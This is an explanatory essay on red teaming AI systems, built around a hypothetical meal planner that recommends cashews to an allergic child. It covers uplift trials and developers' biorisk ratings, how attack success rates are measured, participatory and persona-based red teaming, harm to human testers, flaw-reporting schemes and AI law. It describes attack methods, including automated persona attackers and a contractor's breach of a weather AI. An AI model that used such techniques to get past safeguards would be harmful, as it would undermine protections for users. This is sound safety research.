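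Even practical help in the laboratory doesn't necessarily increase the risk of harm by the same amount. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions about a hypothetical result, but they suggest that the forecasters saw obstacles besides laboratory skill.

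### Newer models and slow trials

The trial is now more than a year old, and developers rate their newer models as more dangerous. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty.

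Mythos 5.2 was also rated below CB-2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult scientific projects. Each of two scenarios had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report in this series of exercises has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the rating but doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

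The laboratory trial can't refute these ratings, because it tested older models. The ratings also don't show that a novice with a current model would succeed in a laboratory, because they are a developer's judgements. A new trial would be the best way to find out, but trials are slow. The 2025 experiment cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

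METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests developers run on each model still predict what people can do with it. The plan suits models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten if a trial reveals a danger, but not open-weight models.

### What each side can fairly claim

Suppose the chain retests its 40 goals after the repairs, with ten conversations each, and no attack succeeds. Advocates of expert testing can say that these testers, with this access and this amount of time, could no longer produce the failures they were looking for. That is good evidence that the repairs worked. But the testers can't use the shortcut for clean trials to claim a failure rate below 0.75 percent (3 ÷ 400), because they chose the conversations instead of drawing them at random from customers' requests.

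Teams that automate red teaming can test the same goals every night and learn from changes in the results. If the planner goes from no failures to five on the night of an update, with the same attacks and the same judge, the update is probably the cause. The team should still read the five conversations, since the judge may have misclassified a new style of answer. A fall in an adaptive attacker's success rate is harder to interpret, because the attacks may have become less varied.

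The exercise had value because it found a cashew fault that could have killed somebody. Critics can still say that the clean retest doesn't prove the planner safe or show whether parents have stopped reading labels. But they can't treat a high attack success rate from a contest like DEF CON's as the rate at which customers would encounter failures.

One confirmed failure in public red teaming is enough to show that a harm exists, whoever found it. The broader claim that outsiders find harms specialists miss requires a comparison. Both groups would have to test the same version of the system for the same amount of time, and a judge would have to assess the conversations without knowing which group wrote them.

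A genuine user report has an advantage here because it shows that a failure has already reached someone in ordinary use. However, an absence of reports proves little, and the number of reports is a poor guide to the rate of harm unless the people reviewing them know who tends to complain.

### What a report should contain

Many of these disputes persist because published results leave out the details needed to resolve them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They recommend that testers who want to compare rates define what they are measuring, make sure the underlying probabilities are comparable, check that answering each test question really would be a failure, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. These recommendations are for measurement,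 and the researchers accept that red teaming is also valuable when it turns up an example nobody expected.

CSET recommends testing a system with and without its safeguards. If the planner suggests an allergen in 30 conversations out of 100 without the filter and in three with it, the filter is preventing most of these failures. If the figure is three in both cases, the filter is making no difference. CSET also suggests comparing how much testers have to change a prompt to get past the safeguards of different versions. The proposed measure is edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. It is easy to calculate but only a rough guide to effort, because an attacker can paste in a page of text in seconds and spend an hour finding one effective word.

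CSET also wants teams to test whole systems as well as individual models, repeat the tests regularly, and release products to small groups of users first to see how people behave. It suggests that developers could define the few things a system is allowed to do and test those limits, instead of trying to list everything it must not do. To make results easier to check, it wants companies to disclose more about their methods and a standards body such as NIST to collect best practices. It considers legal liability and narrow regulation as ways to encourage better testing, but notes that harm from AI is hard to quantify and that liability might not make companies more open.

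A useful report on the planner's first exercise could be short:

> The team tested the planner on the staging copy, with its allergen filter on. Two security testers, a food scientist and a dietitian made ten attempts at each of 40 goals, which they had chosen for severity rather than how often customers raise them. A goal counted as achieved if at least one attempt succeeded. The testers achieved six goals (15 percent), and 12 of the 400 attempts succeeded (3 percent). The food scientist reviewed the nine goals that the automated judge marked as achieved and rejected three. Nobody checked the attempts that the judge marked as failed, so both rates may be too low.

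Another company could use those details to decide whether its own 10 percent was really better. It wouldn't have to copy the procedure exactly. Tests in French and English need different questions, but their results can be comparable if both use the same definition of harm and each judge works well in its own language. Identical procedures can also give misleading results, for example if a developer has trained a new version on the test questions.

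The report should also state which results the chain decided in advance to treat as bad. Mowshowitz complains that for CB-2, readers see the scores rising but don't know which score would have crossed the threshold. If the chain had written down beforehand that one confirmed allergen failure was unacceptable, nobody could later describe the cashew fault as a modest 3 percent problem.

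## Whether it matters who does the testing, and what it costs them

The supermarket chain hired two security testers, a food scientist and a dietitian to attack its meal planner. None of them has a child with a nut allergy. In participatory red teaming, people likely to be harmed act as testers or help set the aims. Its supporters would want the parent of an allergic child on the team for her lived experience, meaning what she knows from having gone through something herself.

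Advocates of participatory testing might argue that someone from outside the usual testing teams would find different faults, would judge the same answers differently, or has a right to take part whatever she finds. Existing studies give little support to the first claim and moderate support to the second, and no study can settle the third. There is also evidence that testing can hurt the people who do it.

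### Do different people find different faults?

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) compared testers who belonged to a demographic group with testers who did not. In January 2024 the researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 hostile conversations with a language model. A program wrote each tester's instructions from a template that specified the rule to break, how hard to push and the kind of use to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group, such as Black women. The researchers planned to have group members carry out half of these attacks and outsiders the other half.

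Members got the model to break the assigned rule 26 percent of the time, and outsiders 29 percent. When the researchers counted violations of any rule, the rates were 41 percent for members and 35 percent for outsiders. Either difference could be due to chance.

This is evidence against the idea that people are much better at provoking a model about their own group. They may still find different faults from other testers, since two testers can have the same success rate without finding the same faults. The instructions also fixed the rule and the group in advance, so nobody could add a new kind of bias to the list, as Indian participants in Singapore did with caste.

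Weidinger and colleagues also compared the subjects of their conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the 2023 DEF CON contest, and chats in which ordinary users had flagged a bad answer. A program sorted nearly 15,000 conversations into 20 clusters by meaning. Requests for advice and recommendations were the most common subject in the chats that users had flagged, at 30 percent, but made up no more than 1.3 percent of the conversations in any of the three red-teaming collections.

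Differences in the tasks may explain that gap better than differences in the people. Testers in *STAR* wrote mostly about race and gender because their instructions told them to. The collections also came from different models, and ordinary users could do things the testers could not, such as upload documents.

Feffer and colleagues' study of instruction sheets gives another reason to check what testers were asked to do before crediting them for the results. In the study's simulated attacks, the kind of harm named in the instructions affected success nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical change of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of model altered them by about 1.31. If an attack normally succeeds 20 percent of the time, those factors would raise the rate to about 24 and 25 percent, respectively.

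The attackers were programs, but wording probably affects human testers too, since psychologists have long known that it changes how people respond to a problem. If the chain gave a parent a sheet about allergies and a security tester a sheet about data leaks, it would learn little about either person from the different faults they found, because the sheets could explain the difference.

### The same answer, judged differently

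*STAR* offers better evidence on judgement. Raters read the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes and decided whether the model had broken the rule. Members of the group under attack said it had in 45 percent of cases, and outsiders in 39 percent. (One sentence in the paper gives 30 percent for outsiders, but its tables give 38 or 39.) Most of the difference came from hate speech, where members flagged 50 percent and outsiders 41 percent. For stereotypes the figures were 44 and 41 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

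A developer would therefore count about 41 hate-speech failures by the same model in every 100 such conversations if it used only outsiders, and about 50 if it used only members. However, the two groups mostly read different conversations. Members alone rated 59 percent of them, outsiders alone rated 24 percent, and both groups rated the remaining 17 percent. Differences between the conversations could explain some of the gap.

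The raters' written reasons suggest that members and outsiders had different standards, and that members weren't always stricter. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which praise a group for a supposed trait. Outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive statement, and they gave the model more credit for disclaimers.

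It is hard to say who was right, because no objective test can show whether a joke demeans somebody. Weidinger and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group deserve priority because they know how such remarks work and bear the consequences. That argument is persuasive for insults whose meaning outsiders may not recognise, but less so for disagreements about the rule's wording, such as whether a story that describes discrimination also "promotes" it. Raters disagreed about this, and one defended a story in which two Asian girls overcome prejudice.

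The researchers kept such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote, which can hide a minority's view. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. For the meal planner, this process might show that a parent rejects any recipe with a "may contain nuts" ingredient while the dietitian accepts it with a warning, so the chain would know it needs a clearer rule.

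### Who decides what counts as harm?

Someone has to decide what counts as harmful before testers can check for it. Gillespie and colleagues, four researchers at Microsoft, observe that AI companies readily admit their models will produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what is harmful. Red teams have often had to invent their own lists of harms while a product was already in development.

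The researchers see a parallel with content moderation, the work of removing unacceptable posts from social media. Platforms at first relied on their employees' instincts, under a rule one scholar summarised as "Feel bad? Take it down". Those employees often underestimated the harm to women, ethnic minorities, and people with stigmatised sexual or gender identities. As complaints and bad publicity grew, platforms passed much of the work to contractors, and the public still had little say in the rules. AI companies now test for many of the same problems, including hate speech, self-harm and misinformation, and have also often acted after complaints.

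Gillespie and colleagues argue from history and their earlier research; they collected no new data on red teams. The parallel with social media is still a good reason to ask who writes the rules. If anything, an AI company bears more responsibility than a social media platform, because its own product generates the offending text.

Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, make a more practical case. They want people with lived experience to help design evaluations, collect the data and interpret the results. According to a summary of *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, the public can contribute at five stages. The examples here apply them to the meal planner:

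| Stage | What a parent might contribute |
|---|---|
| Equipoise (identifying a question that is still open) | Asking whether families check labels less once they use the planner |
| Measurement | Pointing out that a near miss at the table matters even if nobody eats the food |
| Explanation | Suggesting that tired parents skip the warning because it appears below the recipe |
| Inference | Noticing that the test families all cook at home, so the result may not apply to school lunches |
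| Interpretation | Saying whether one dangerous menu a year is tolerable |

Scientists may object that such contributions are subjective, unreliable, costly or too local to support general conclusions. Matias and Price answer with examples from established traditions of participatory science. Their article is a review by people who favour participation. *The Data are Clear* (2025), an account from Price's organisation, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), says that the pair set out hoping to show that participation strengthens AI science. The review makes a benefit plausible, but it doesn't test red teaming with and without the public. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *Participatory AI Research Network* (2026) reports that more than a hundred people got in touch after reading the review, and the coalition has formed a network for them.

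A right to take part in testing can't depend on better results, or people would lose it whenever their participation failed to improve them. Its defenders can compare it to a patient's right to a say in treatment, which doesn't depend on the patient knowing more medicine than the doctor. People who will live with a system's mistakes have a similar claim to help decide which mistakes are acceptable.

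It is hard to work out what the right to a say in the rules requires. Members of a group disagree with one another, and a few volunteers can't speak for everyone with an allergy or for every Black woman. The right also doesn't imply that anyone should have to attack the system.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Recruiting real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to give automated attackers an identity. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) added personas, or short descriptions of invented people, to RainbowPlus, a program that keeps an archive of varied attacks. Some personas were experts in manipulation, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. A language model rewrote each attack as the assigned persona might have worded it.

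The first experiment used one target model. Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaTeaming*, extended it to six, with these average results:

| Attacker | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With a "historical revisionist" | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With a "stay-at-home mom" | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With a "yoga instructor" | 13.3% | 0.633 |
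| With newly generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With newly generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Using invented experts as personas made the attacks more successful. Invented ordinary users made little difference to success, but generating many of them produced the most varied wording. Personas are therefore useful for widening an automated search.

The two experiments are much weaker evidence of what real people would find, because neither compared the simulated mother with actual mothers. According to the 2025 paper, the method isn't designed to imitate realistically how people with these identities would attack a model. One successful prompt introduced its writer as "a concerned stay-at-home mom", which is how an outsider might imagine such a person writing. One of 11 practitioners who tried the 2026 version similarly complained that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders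 describing a group.

Simulation also does little for the other two claims. In both experiments a language model judged the answers, and the 2025 paper warns that such judges may do badly on subjective matters such as bias against marginalised groups. An invented parent also can't exercise a real parent's right to be heard. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, an article by three specialists in patient involvement and a member of the public, raises the same objection in health research, where a company now offers discussions with AI-generated patients. The writers fear that such discussions will replace patients' voices and that researchers will lose what they learn from meeting real people.

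Personas may be more valuable for protecting human testers. Ten of the 11 practitioners wrote a persona based on themselves, but they were more willing to pursue harmful material through an invented character. One said that writing "I" had "felt too close". Deng and colleagues suggest that testers could switch between the two kinds of persona to limit the strain, though invented characters may produce less realistic requests. All the practitioners used the tools in the same order, so practice may have affected how they worked with personas.

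### Testing a stereotype about oneself

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied red teaming by people who are themselves targets of the stereotypes being tested. They worked in South Korea, where many people look down on universities outside the Seoul area and use the derogatory term *jibangdae* for them. Their graduates can face discrimination in hiring, friendship and marriage. Family income and place of residence affect who gets into a prestigious university, but the prejudice is still easy to defend as a fair judgement of merit.

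The researchers advertised on two online forums with a warning about offensive content, and 117 people responded. They asked applicants about past discomfort with the stereotype and screened them for symptoms of trauma. They excluded the seven people who showed symptoms and gave them information about counselling. The final group was 20 students and graduates aged 19 to 38.

After a 20-minute lesson on AI bias and red teaming, each participant spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce stereotypes about regional universities. Most chose ChatGPT. Participants could adapt example prompts, and many drew on their own lives. One who had worked as a private tutor made up a scenario in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend.

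The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. They noticed harms that a simple search for insults might miss, such as a chatbot treating discrimination as a fact of life and advising them to overcome it by working harder. Several said that outsiders couldn't have asked such searching questions, but the study included no outsiders for comparison.

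Participants filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. The effect size here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. An effect size of 1 is large and 0.2 is small.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how people value their group and think others value it) | Fell | 0.47 |
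| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | About 0.27 |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | About 0.09 |

The last two effect sizes are calculated from the published test statistics. With 20 people, a change needed an effect size of about 0.47 to be statistically significant. The fall in collective self-esteem only just reached that threshold, and the study could have missed a modest fall in personal self-esteem. The results therefore don't show that the work left participants' view of themselves unharmed.

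Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. These included a pounding heart, shame, and a tendency to accept the chatbot's remarks instead of disputing them. One participant said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". A successful attack could hurt because it produced an insult, but a man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make ChatGPT call him inferior.

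Yet 14 of the 20 participants thought 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. In interviews, participants described a sense of agency. They said they had learned how easily they could steer a chatbot, trusted it less, and hoped their work would protect others from the same prejudice. Some took pride in turning a painful experience into useful knowledge.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't establish what caused the participants' distress or their sense of agency. Distress might have risen just as much if they had attacked a stereotype about somebody else, or if graduates of prestigious universities had done the same task. Filling in a questionnaire about stigma twice could also have made people more aware of it. The sense of agency might come from the lesson, from the attention of sympathetic researchers, or from learning to attack a chatbot on any subject.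 Kim and colleagues didn't follow participants over time, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

The choice of participants adds further uncertainty. Excluding people with symptoms of trauma probably made the average reaction milder, while choosing people who had felt hurt by the stereotype may have made it stronger. The study is good evidence that distress rose during this kind of session and that some people valued the experience anyway, but it can't show how much of either was due to participants testing a stereotype about themselves.

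### Pay, consent and support

Most people who test AI for a living look for many kinds of harm, often for much longer than 45 minutes. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this work "interactional labor" because testers have to help create the disturbing material as well as read it. For example, a red teamer might spend an afternoon thinking and writing like a racist, while a content moderator might see a racist post that somebody else wrote.

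Red teaming can cause moral injury, the guilt or shame that people feel after doing or witnessing something that violates their values. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not prevent it. Pendse and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a simulated learner whenever she made a mistake. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, even when she communicated only by text. Red teamers in earlier research reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

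We don't know how common such reactions are. Much of the argument relies on evidence from other jobs, and Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 generally felt positive about their tasks. But employers don't need an exact rate to take precautions against a known hazard, and Pendse and colleagues argue that testers' mental health is a workplace safety issue.

Testers interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that most companies offered no formal psychological support, so colleagues looked after one another or kept quiet. One tester said managers had gradually moved all the testing of AI-generated pornography to women because they thought it was harming the men. That is one person's account, but it shows how an employer can shift a risk to other workers without reducing it.

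Gillespie and colleagues explain how testers' conditions depend on their employment. Permanent staff have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from complaining in public. Contractors, often overseas, tend to have fewer protections. Volunteers get whatever support the organisers provide. The organisers of the DEF CON contest had therapists on call, and when nobody used them, they took this as a sign that the event was safe. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they don't realise they need one.

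Critics also accuse companies of extraction, meaning that they take a community's painful knowledge and give little back. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their marginalisation can easily become exploitative, and that companies may rely unfairly on their minority employees to do it. Paying people answers part of the charge. *STAR* paid testers at or above the local living wage, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. The Korean participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or about $15 to $19 an hour. But even a well-paid tester may have no say in what the company does with her experience.

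To protect participants, Kim and colleagues described the likely content before people signed up and again before the session began. Participants could stop at any time and keep their full pay, and one stopped ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and participants did a breathing exercise and had a discussion after the attacks. For future exercises, Kim and colleagues recommend teaching participants more about how AI produces biased answers and offering longer-term support in case distress appears later.

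They also want organisers to count good answers as successes. In their study only discriminatory answers counted, although some participants felt comforted when the chatbot refused to insult them. Recording good answers would give testers something other than insults to collect and give developers examples of replies that members of the group find respectful.

Nobody has shown which of these measures work. The Korean researchers used theirs all at once and didn't compare them. Borrowing from content moderation may help. Showing moderators images in grey can reduce the strain without affecting their judgement, but too much blurring makes it hard to assess the risk. Screening protects the people most likely to suffer but also excludes some of those who know the harm best.

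Automation can reduce the number of people who have to write hostile prompts, but somebody still has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their simulated attacks. Gillespie and colleagues fear that automation will make the remaining workers easier to overlook and draw money away from their support.

### An experiment that could settle part of the dispute

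Kim and colleagues call for directly comparing members of a stereotyped group with outsiders, both on what they find and on how much the work burdens them. One version would recruit graduates of regional universities and graduates of prestigious ones in Seoul. The researchers would randomly assign people in each group to probe a model for stereotypes about regional universities, stereotypes about elderly people, or factual errors. Everyone would use the same model and get the same training, pay and time. Their instructions would differ only in the target.

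Questionnaires before the session, straight afterwards and a month later would help to separate the possible causes of distress:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Distress rises equally after all three tasks | Any testing session is stressful |
| Distress rises after both stereotype tasks, by similar amounts in both groups | Offensive material is stressful whoever it targets |
| Distress rises most when regional graduates attack the stereotype about themselves | Testing a stereotype about one's own group has an extra cost |

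The same comparison would show whether the sense of agency depends on the subject. The researchers would need about 64 people in each of the six combinations of group and task, or 384 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between any two combinations. They would also need to keep the Korean study's safeguards and stop early if people were suffering serious harm.

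Researchers comparing groups of testers should count distinct faults as well as successful attacks. Suppose a team of outsiders finds 30 faults, and a team of regional graduates then finds 18 that the outsiders missed. Almost any second team would find something new, so if a second team of outsiders would have added ten, the graduates' experience accounts for at most eight of the 18. Raters from both groups should judge every conversation without knowing who wrote it, which would also correct the main weakness of the comparison in *STAR*.

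The experiment would help organisers choose how to involve people, though it couldn't show whether people have a right to take part. If members of a group were better at judging answers but no better at attacking the system, organisers could ask them to help write the rules and rate a limited sample of answers, and leave most of the attacking to others. If members also found many faults that extra outsiders missed, organisers would have a stronger reason to invite them to attack the system themselves, with proper pay and support.

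## Whether developers must act on what testers and users find

A hired tester or a parent may discover that the meal planner offers cashews to an allergic child, but only someone with authority over the planner can decide to fix it. The cases for expert testing and for public participation are both much weaker if developers don't act on the findings. Managers may ignore a finding from their own testers, and an outsider may have no safe way to report one.

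### How findings stall inside a company

The most detailed account of stalled findings is *Organization Matters*, for which three researchers at Syracuse University interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved testing generative AI, including company employees, contractors and academics. More than half had done this work for less than a year. The researchers recruited people through online platforms and referrals, and heard mainly the testers' side. Their study can therefore show how findings get lost, but it can't establish how often this happens.

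Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. By then, acting on a serious finding can mean redoing finished work and missing a launch date. One contractor's team tested a weather prediction system, got in through a back door and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The team also produced fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought these might attract attention on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The contractor said the defenders could not repair the fault, which lay in the system's basic design. Another contractor said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later.

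The researchers call this organisational resistance. They use "organisational inertia" for a different problem, where testers find little because of how they work. Testers who talk to the developers every day may look for faults only where the developers expect them. One manager told testers not to reuse attacks already described online, assuming that the engineers would have fixed those weaknesses. A regression test could easily have checked that assumption.

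Some companies act on findings only enough to stay out of trouble. One outside expert tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, which left little room to look for other harms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in its industry. She thought regulators would pursue only the worst offender and that the safest company would give its customers worse service.

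Testers also tended to have little standing, so their objections might not delay a launch. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

*Organization Matters* recommends starting red teaming during design and continuing it throughout development. It also recommends studying the people who use a system, including those who might abuse it, and bringing in members of the public, who can speak more freely than employees. Early testing would remove one motive for ignoring a finding, because changing a plan costs less than rebuilding a product. But managers with the power to stop late tests could stop early ones too. Outsiders limit that power more than early testing does, provided they can publish what they find.

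### Reporting a fault from outside

An outsider may not know whom to tell about a flaw, and may fear a lawsuit for having looked for it. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel say that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. They also summarise a plan that they and 32 co-authors set out in the March 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

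Suppose a nutrition lecturer notices that the meal planner sometimes treats rice left out overnight as safe. Under the plan, she would fill in a standard flaw report, identifying the system, the time, the steps to reproduce the answer and the policy it violates. She would also state how often the fault occurs, for example in 12 of 100 similar requests. That figure would help address Paras's objection that a company can't base a policy on one strange answer.

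To get the figure, the lecturer might have to use a program to send 100 requests, and a company's terms of service may forbid automated data collection. The plan therefore includes a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its published rules. It also includes flaw bounties, or payments for reports. Many existing bounties cover only security faults and would pay the lecturer nothing for reporting bad advice about rice. Longpre and Appel want companies to cover safety and trustworthiness as well.

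The rice fault comes from the model that the supermarket chain rents, so other companies' products may share it, but the lecturer can't know which ones. Under the plan, she would send the report to a central Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass it to the chain, the model's supplier and anyone else affected.

Developers had little of this in place when the plan came out. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing, and that company policies often discouraged it. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a set of standard terms that companies can adopt. According to CyberScoop, the terms build on a 2022 US Justice Department policy of no longer seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. HackerOne wants similar protection for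 people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour.

Good faith may be harder to define for AI testing. HackerOne's documentation, *Safe Harbor*, refers disagreements about it to common practice in security research, which offers more guidance on breaking into a database than on repeatedly asking a chatbot for medical advice.

It is unclear how many leading developers had adopted HackerOne's terms or the standard flaw report by late 2026. Bounties are more familiar, and several developers have put up prize money for Gray Swan's contests. But the organisers choose the targets in a contest, and nobody had asked the lecturer to look for the fault she found.

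The plan would not require developers to fix anything, even if every developer adopted all of it. A good report is harder to dismiss, and a safe harbour lets the person who wrote the report go public if the company does nothing. The threat of publicity works best for faults that would embarrass the company. It would do less for the kidney patients, whose menus look harmless to most readers. A company is more likely to fix faults like that if it receives many combined reports or has a legal duty to act.

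### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for red teaming. Its *Article 55* has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models. Providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises these models. Under *Recital 114*, which explains the rule, they may use their own testers or independent ones "as appropriate". Article 55 doesn't require providers to publish the results, and authorities must keep the documents confidential.

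Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Its safety rules, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are more demanding than the law. A developer has to define measurable levels of risk and justify in advance which it will accept. It may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. Of the rules discussed here, this comes closest to requiring developers to fix problems, although each developer sets its own threshold for acceptable risk.

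The code also requires developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Developers may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing private data. They also can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless disclosure would make a serious risk worse. The code gives outside evaluators much of the protection that Longpre and Appel want, but it may not cover a customer who finds a fault by chance.

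Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must give the AI Office a full report on each model, but they need to publish a summary only if it helps to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission lists community consultation, user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as possible ways to gather information, but developers can choose other methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined.

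The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August as the date from which the Commission could demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls.

### What American law requires

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their red-team test results and describe any measures they had taken in response. It did not require them to publish the results or fix the problems they found. After the order was revoked, no equivalent federal requirement replaced it, but three states have since passed their own laws.

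California acted first, in September 2025. Its law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks, though the law doesn't specify adversarial testing. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved.

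*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law sets no minimum standard for these promises. A company could say it does almost nothing about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new framework. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company can't safely claim to do more than it does.

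California legislators had considered stronger checks. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a draft that would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. ARI praised the version that legislators passed in 2025 for requiring reasonable safety protocols, but an amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced it with duties much closer to California's. The main difference is that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version dropped outside audits. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according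 to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Laws in California and New York let members of the public report critical incidents to a state office. Each state's office must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. Both laws also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, so a person who reports a fault may never learn what happened to the report.

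Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must describe each failure to comply and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

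Levi and colleagues say the audit covers the developer's obligations under the law, while DLA Piper (2026) quotes wording that limits it to the section on safety frameworks. In either case, the auditor checks whether the company kept the promises in its framework, and those promises may be weak. Levi and colleagues list fines for failing to publish a required document, get an audit or report an incident, but not for ignoring an auditor's recommendation.

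| Rule | Adversarial testing | Publication | Repair | Public input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Required | Not required | Must mitigate systemic risks | Not required |
| EU code (voluntary) | Required, usually with outside evaluators | Summaries where they help manage risk | Required before release if the developer judges a risk unacceptable | Optional |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Developers reported their results to the government | Not required | Developers described their response | Not required |
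| California SB 53 | Not specified | Framework and summaries of assessments | Developer must follow its own framework | Public can report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Not specified | Framework and summaries of assessments | Developer must follow its own framework | Public can report critical incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not specified in the law firms' accounts | Framework, summaries and redacted audit | Developer must follow its own framework; auditor recommends improvements | None in the law firms' accounts |

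None of the state laws would make anyone repair the cashew fault. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also includes only certain types of incident, and a dangerous recipe is not one of them. The supermarket chain would also be exempt because it rents its model. A family whose child ate the cashews would have to rely on ordinary law, as Jake Moffatt did against Air Canada.

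### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

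Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. Established companies could find it easier than new rivals to pay for evaluators and absorb delays, which is a reason to examine which companies the rules would cover and who would choose the evaluators. But it doesn't show that the tests would be useless, and Anthropic would have to obey the rules too.

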